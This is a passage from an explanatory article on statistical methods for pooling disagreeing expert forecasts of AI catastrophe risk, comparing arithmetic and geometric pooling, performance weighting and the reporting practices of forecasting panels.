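| 0.01% | 2,500 | 12 | 75% |

In the last row, both experts have found evidence for a catastrophe, so the pooled probability is far higher than either forecast. The same two forecasts can justify a pooled probability of 0.03% or 75%, and an organiser who recorded only the forecasts could not tell which was right.

The participants are also unlikely to have shared a prior. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people reason by Bayes' rule from the same prior, and each knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows, and so on, their forecasts must be equal. The worried and sceptical participants read each other's arguments for eight weeks and remained more than a hundredfold apart. Either they started from different priors, or they gave the same evidence different weights, or they did not reason by Bayes' rule. The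 formula doesn't apply in any of these cases.

### What the rules preserve

A question about catastrophe often combines several outcomes. Suppose the worried expert's 20% consists of 19% for extinction and 1% for a permanent loss of human control without extinction, while the sceptic's 0.12% consists of 0.01% for extinction and 0.11% for loss of control. The arithmetic means for the two outcomes are 9.5% and 0.56%, which add up to 10.1%. That equals the mean of the experts' totals, so the organisers get the same result whether they merge the outcomes before or after pooling.

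Under the geometric rule, the pooled risk can depend on whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. With three outcomes (extinction, loss of control and neither), the rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the means to add up to 100%. This gives 0.48% for extinction and 0.37% for loss of control, or about 0.85% together. Merging extinction and loss of control into one outcome before pooling gives 1.7%, so the organisers could double the pooled risk by asking a broader question.

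Medians can be inconsistent too. If one expert gives 10% to extinction alone, another gives 10% to loss of control alone and a third gives 0% to both, the median for each outcome is 0%, but the median for either happening is 10%. The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, under mild conditions and with at least three outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only pooling rules that always avoid this inconsistency.

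The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage, known as external Bayesianity. If the experts agree on the likelihood ratio of new evidence, the pooled forecast is the same whether they update before pooling or the organiser updates the pooled forecast afterwards. Suppose both experts accept a new test result and give it a likelihood ratio of 3. The worried expert moves from 20% to 43% and the sceptic from 0.12% to 0.36%, and the geometric pool of their new forecasts is 4.9%. The organiser would also get 4.9% by pooling the old forecasts and then tripling the pooled odds. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 21.6% if the experts update first and 25.1% if the organiser pools first.

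The statistician Christian Genest characterised the geometric family by this property in 1984. No standard rule has both this property and McConway's, except adopting one expert's forecasts alone.

External Bayesianity is valuable for a panel whose forecasts have to keep up with the news. But it requires the experts to agree on how strongly the news counts. If o₁ and o₂ are the experts' odds and L₁ and L₂ are the likelihood ratios they give the new evidence, the geometric pool after they update is

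√(L₁o₁ × L₂o₂) = √(L₁L₂) × √(o₁o₂)

When both ratios are 3, the first factor on the right is 3, and an organiser can apply it to the old pool. When the ratios differ, the organiser would have to use their geometric mean.

Suppose the new evidence is a theoretical argument. The worried expert gives it a ratio of 10, while the sceptic gives it a ratio of 1 because he or she doesn't accept such arguments as evidence. The worried expert moves to 71%, the sceptic stays at 0.12%, and the pooled probability rises from 1.7% to 5.2%. To produce the same rise by updating the pooled probability directly, the organiser would have to give the argument a ratio of about 3.2, which neither expert accepts. The pooled probability should have risen to 15% by the worried expert's standard and stayed at 1.7% by the sceptic's. Geometric pooling therefore averages the experts' standards of evidence as well as their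 forecasts, even though no one has argued for that compromise.

### Matching the rule to the disagreement

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) examine which rule is correct for a given way of producing the forecasts. They set up simple models of two sources answering a yes-or-no question, calculate the true probability in each, and compare it with the results of common pooling rules. They also simulate each model at least 100,000 times to check the formulas. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the rules give results from 55% to 86%, and each rule is exactly right in some situation.

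The arithmetic mean is correct when the sources describe alternative cases and nobody knows which one applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" may refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%.

Geometric pooling is correct when both sources rely on the same evidence, or when each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies. If one evaluation finds that an AI system fails 12 of 20 tasks and another finds that it fails 18 of 20, geometrically pooling the two estimates of the failure rate gives the same answer as a single evaluation with 15 failures in 20. Multiplying the estimates gives the answer for 30 failures in 40, which is right only if the evaluations used different tasks.

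The Cambridge example is the closest of these situations to the dispute between the camps. The worried and sceptical experts have different pictures of how advanced AI will behave, and a policymaker doesn't know which is accurate. If each camp's forecast is right given its own picture, she should use 10.1% if she thinks each picture has a 50% chance of being accurate, and 2.1% if she gives the worried experts' picture a 10% chance.

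An expert's forecast may already allow for the possibility that the other camp is right. A sceptic might think the risk is only 0.02% if her own picture is accurate, but give a 0.5% chance to the worried camp's picture, on which the risk is 20%. She would then report 0.995 × 0.02% + 0.005 × 20%, or 0.12%. Most of that figure is an allowance for her own error, so a policymaker who is averaging the two camps' forecasts would need the 0.02% instead. Using 0.12% would barely change the mean, because the worried camp's forecast dominates it, but the same mistake with a worried expert's forecast could have a large effect. If he would say 40% on his own picture but reports 20% to allow for the sceptics being right, averaging his 20% with their forecasts would count their view twice.

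An organiser who can't tell how the experts' evidence is related might look for a pooling rule that works tolerably well in every case. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) measure a rule by its worst-case regret, the most its average squared error can exceed that of an ideal forecaster who knows everything the experts know. For two experts whose evidence is independent in a technical sense, their rule based on weighted log-odds has a regret of at most 0.0255. They prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below about 0.0234.

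If the experts' information can be related in any way, no pooling rule has a lower worst-case regret than always answering 50%. For example, two experts might each see a different one of two coin tosses and forecast whether the coins will match. Each says 50%, because one coin reveals nothing about the match, although together they know the answer. Both forecasts are 50% whether or not the coins match, so any rule for pooling them has an average squared error of at least 0.25, compared with zero for someone who saw both coins. Always answering 50% never has an average squared error above 0.25, so no rule has a lower regret in the worst case.

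Even the better guarantee is of little use for rare catastrophes. A forecaster who was always wrong by 16 percentage points would have a regret of 0.0255. If the true risk were 1.7%, reporting 10.1% would add only 0.007 to the expected squared error, so the guarantee can't help an organiser choose between the arithmetic and geometric means. Chen and colleagues also assume that each expert applies Bayes' rule correctly to a private signal, so their model doesn't cover experts who know the same things but disagree about what counts as evidence.

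In some fields, organisers can use past cases to learn how experts' forecasts are related. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, imagine a hospital with years of records of what its doctors predicted for each type of patient. Suppose there are three equally common types, A, B and C. One doctor can't distinguish A from B and gives both a 30% chance of a hidden disease. Another can't distinguish B from C, and gives A 10% and both B and C 60%. If both doctors' probabilities are accurate on average, the rate for A is 10% and the average for A and B is 30%, so the rate for B must be 50%. The average for B and C is 60%, so the rate for C must be 70%. The hospital can therefore make better forecasts than either doctor without finding out which patients had the disease. But it has to know how common each type is and how each doctor responds to it, and there are no comparable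 records for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### Weighting experts by their past performance

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for giving more weight to better experts. In his "classical model", each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for about ten or more seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know.

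An expert's percentiles divide the possible answers to each seed question into four intervals. If her ranges are accurate, 5% of the answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. The analysts compare these shares, p, with the observed shares, s, by calculating

I = Σ s ln(s/p)

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. The analysts find it by comparing 2NI, where N is the number of seed questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

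Suppose one of ten answers falls above an expert's 95th percentile and the other nine fall in her two middle intervals, five in the lower and four in the upper. Her calibration score is about 0.68. A second expert is overconfident, so two answers fall below his range and three above it, with three in his lower middle interval and two in the upper. His score is about 0.014.

Wider ranges are more likely to contain the true value but are less informative, so the analysts also give each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analysts can set it to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more between experts. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice his colleague's, she would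 still receive about 96% of the weight. The pooled forecast is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions.

Researchers have used the model on subjects such as volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease. Critics objected that early tests scored the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke answered this in 2017 by setting the weights with most of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. On a measure combining calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The advantage came from the narrower ranges of the performance-weighted pools, since the equally weighted pools were better calibrated on the held-out questions. This is a good record for quantities similar to the seed questions.

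Peng and colleagues found that learned weights also help when the forecasters are language models. They tested 70 models in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker models, combined with weights learned from other questions, did at least as well as the group's best model. Adding more models to the pool did not consistently improve the forecasts further.

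Suitable seed questions are hard to find for long-run AI outcomes. No expert has a record of forecasting extinctions, so the seeds would have to be about something else, and the choice could determine the result. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, questions about AI test scores would have favoured the domain experts, while questions about clean energy would have favoured the superforecasters. The pooled risk would be 19% if the seeds gave the worried expert 96% of the weight, but 0.9% if they gave the sceptic 96%. Short-run accuracy in the tournament also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so there is little evidence that any set of seeds would identify the better judges of extinction risk.

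Cooke's weights are still worth calculating for outcomes a few years away, because a panel such as LEAP already collects percentiles on many quantities that become known by then.

### The case against combining

The climate researchers David Keith and Granger Morgan think organisers should often leave disagreeing forecasts separate. In 1995, they published interviews with 16 climate scientists and reported each scientist's forecast individually. One of the scientists expected far less warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide than the others did, and was very sure of it. In an essay the following year, Keith argued that combining forecasts is usually inappropriate when the experts hold different models of how the world works. The number of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that it is correct, so a pooled forecast partly measures how popular each model is among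 the invited experts.

This objection applies especially to AI. Adding a respondent to a poll of voters makes the estimate of public opinion more accurate. In the table above, adding a second worried expert doubles the median, but the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on how many worried experts accept an invitation to the panel.

Combining forecasts can also distort calculations that use them, because experts with different models tend to disagree about several things. Suppose the worried expert thinks a proposed safety law would halve the 20% risk, and the sceptic thinks it would remove nine tenths of the 0.12% risk. The law would prevent 10 percentage points of risk by the worried expert's estimates and 0.11 by the sceptic's, an average of about 5. An analyst who averages the inputs first gets a risk of 10.1% and a reduction of 70%, and concludes that the law would prevent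 about 7 points. That figure combines the worried expert's high risk estimate with the sceptic's optimism about the law, although neither expert holds both views. Morgan recommends running the whole analysis separately with each expert's judgements to see whether their differences matter for the decision.

### When a decision needs one number

The usual reply is that a government has to act somehow, and any choice implies a probability. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe and costs one thirtieth as much as the harm. Someone who only compares expected costs should adopt it if the risk is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. A government that rejects the measure on the same basis is acting as if the risk were below 3.3%, even if nobody in it has named a number. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the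 unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Averaging also has a mathematical advantage, because the squared error of the arithmetic mean is never larger than the experts' average squared error. If no catastrophe occurs, the worried expert's squared error is 0.04 and the sceptic's is almost zero, for an average of 0.02, while the 10.1% pool has a squared error of 0.01. If a catastrophe does occur, the experts' average is 0.819 and the pool's is 0.809. A policymaker who doesn't know which expert to trust therefore does better on average by using the mean than by picking one at random. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and people who share an evidence standard may all be wrong in the same direction.

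These are good reasons for a decision-maker to settle on a probability, but the panel's organisers don't have to choose it for her. From the two forecasts, she can work out how much credence she must give the worried camp for the measure to be worthwhile. If w is the probability that this camp's picture is accurate, the overall risk is 20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w), which exceeds 3.3% when w is above 16%. She then has to defend her judgement about the two camps, which others can examine and dispute. By accepting the panel's arithmetic mean, she would have set w at 50% without noticing, while accepting the geometric mean of 1.7% would have meant acting as if w were about 8%.

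Often the camps' disagreement won't affect the decision. A measure that costs a thousandth of the harm is worth adopting at any risk above 0.1%, so both the worried expert and the sceptic should support it. One that costs a quarter of the harm is worth adopting only if the risk is above 25%, so both should reject it. The disagreement matters only for measures whose break-even risk lies between the camps' estimates of 0.12% and 20%, and a panel could report which proposals fall in that range. Experts will also disagree about what a measure costs and whether it works, so organisers would have to ask about those too.

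Tammet and colleagues prove that for two forecasts, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%, so any of them can be used to judge whether an event is more likely than not. But preventive measures against catastrophes can be justified at much lower probabilities, where the rules can conflict. If a measure is justified above 3.3%, for example, the arithmetic mean can be above that threshold while the geometric mean of odds is below it.

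### What panels publish

The simplest alternative to a pooled figure is to report each group separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does this for a pilot study of whether AI progress will soon speed up so much that six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, take only two. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Separate medians tell readers more than a merged one would, but these groups are based on profession and don't necessarily match the camps in a disagreement. On LEAP, panellists differ more within professions than between them. Grouping panellists by their forecasts would guarantee a gap between the groups, so researchers would need to group them by their answers to other questions, such as what they accept as evidence.

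Publishing the full spread of answers avoids having to define camps. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty about a Millennium Prize Problem by reporting that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%, which are presumably the panel's upper and lower quartiles. The spread can also reveal a division that an average would hide. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, Portfolio reports, 34% chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one. The average answer would be close to the current pace, which only 29% chose.

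In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report both the mean and the median probability that respondents gave for extinction or a similar outcome. Across the three main versions of the question, the means were between 14.4% and 19.4%, while the medians were 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues also report the width of the middle half of the answers, which was between 19 and 29 percentage points, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10%. A newspaper can therefore quote a risk of 5% or 19% from the same survey without misreporting it.

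Grace and colleagues pool forecasts of dates by fitting a smooth curve to each researcher's answers, showing how the probability of a milestone rises over time, and taking the arithmetic mean of the curves. The widely quoted date of 2047 for machines doing every task comes from this average, which gives equal weight to the fixed-year and fixed-probability wordings of the question. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027, which could mean that most researchers gave about 10%, or that one in ten was certain and the rest gave 0%.

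Readers can also mistake a precise estimate of the average for agreement among researchers. The confidence band around the average curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and say that the predictions had not converged.

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and made different choices. He replaced the mean of the curves with the median, though he was quite uncertain which was more appropriate. He also shaded the region containing the middle half of the individual curves to show how much researchers disagree. He merged the questions about all tasks and all occupations into a single estimate because he found that people had quoted the 2023 survey's date for tasks far more often than its date for occupations, 2116. Merging the questions prevents selective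 quotation but hides the gap between the two answers.

LEAP reports separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute has good reason not to merge them, because the public made up more than three quarters of the panel at its launch and would dominate a combined median. LEAP gives the experts' median for most questions, and also publishes their pooled distribution where panellists provide ranges.

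Metaculus, by contrast, displays one "community prediction" for each question. According to the site's FAQ, each forecaster's latest forecast is numbered from oldest to newest, and the nth gets a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the weighted median for a yes-or-no question, and a weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasters' probability distributions for a date or a quantity. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 carry about half of the weight, so the prediction responds quickly to news. It would also shift toward one camp's view if a dozen of its members resubmitted unchanged forecasts on the same day.
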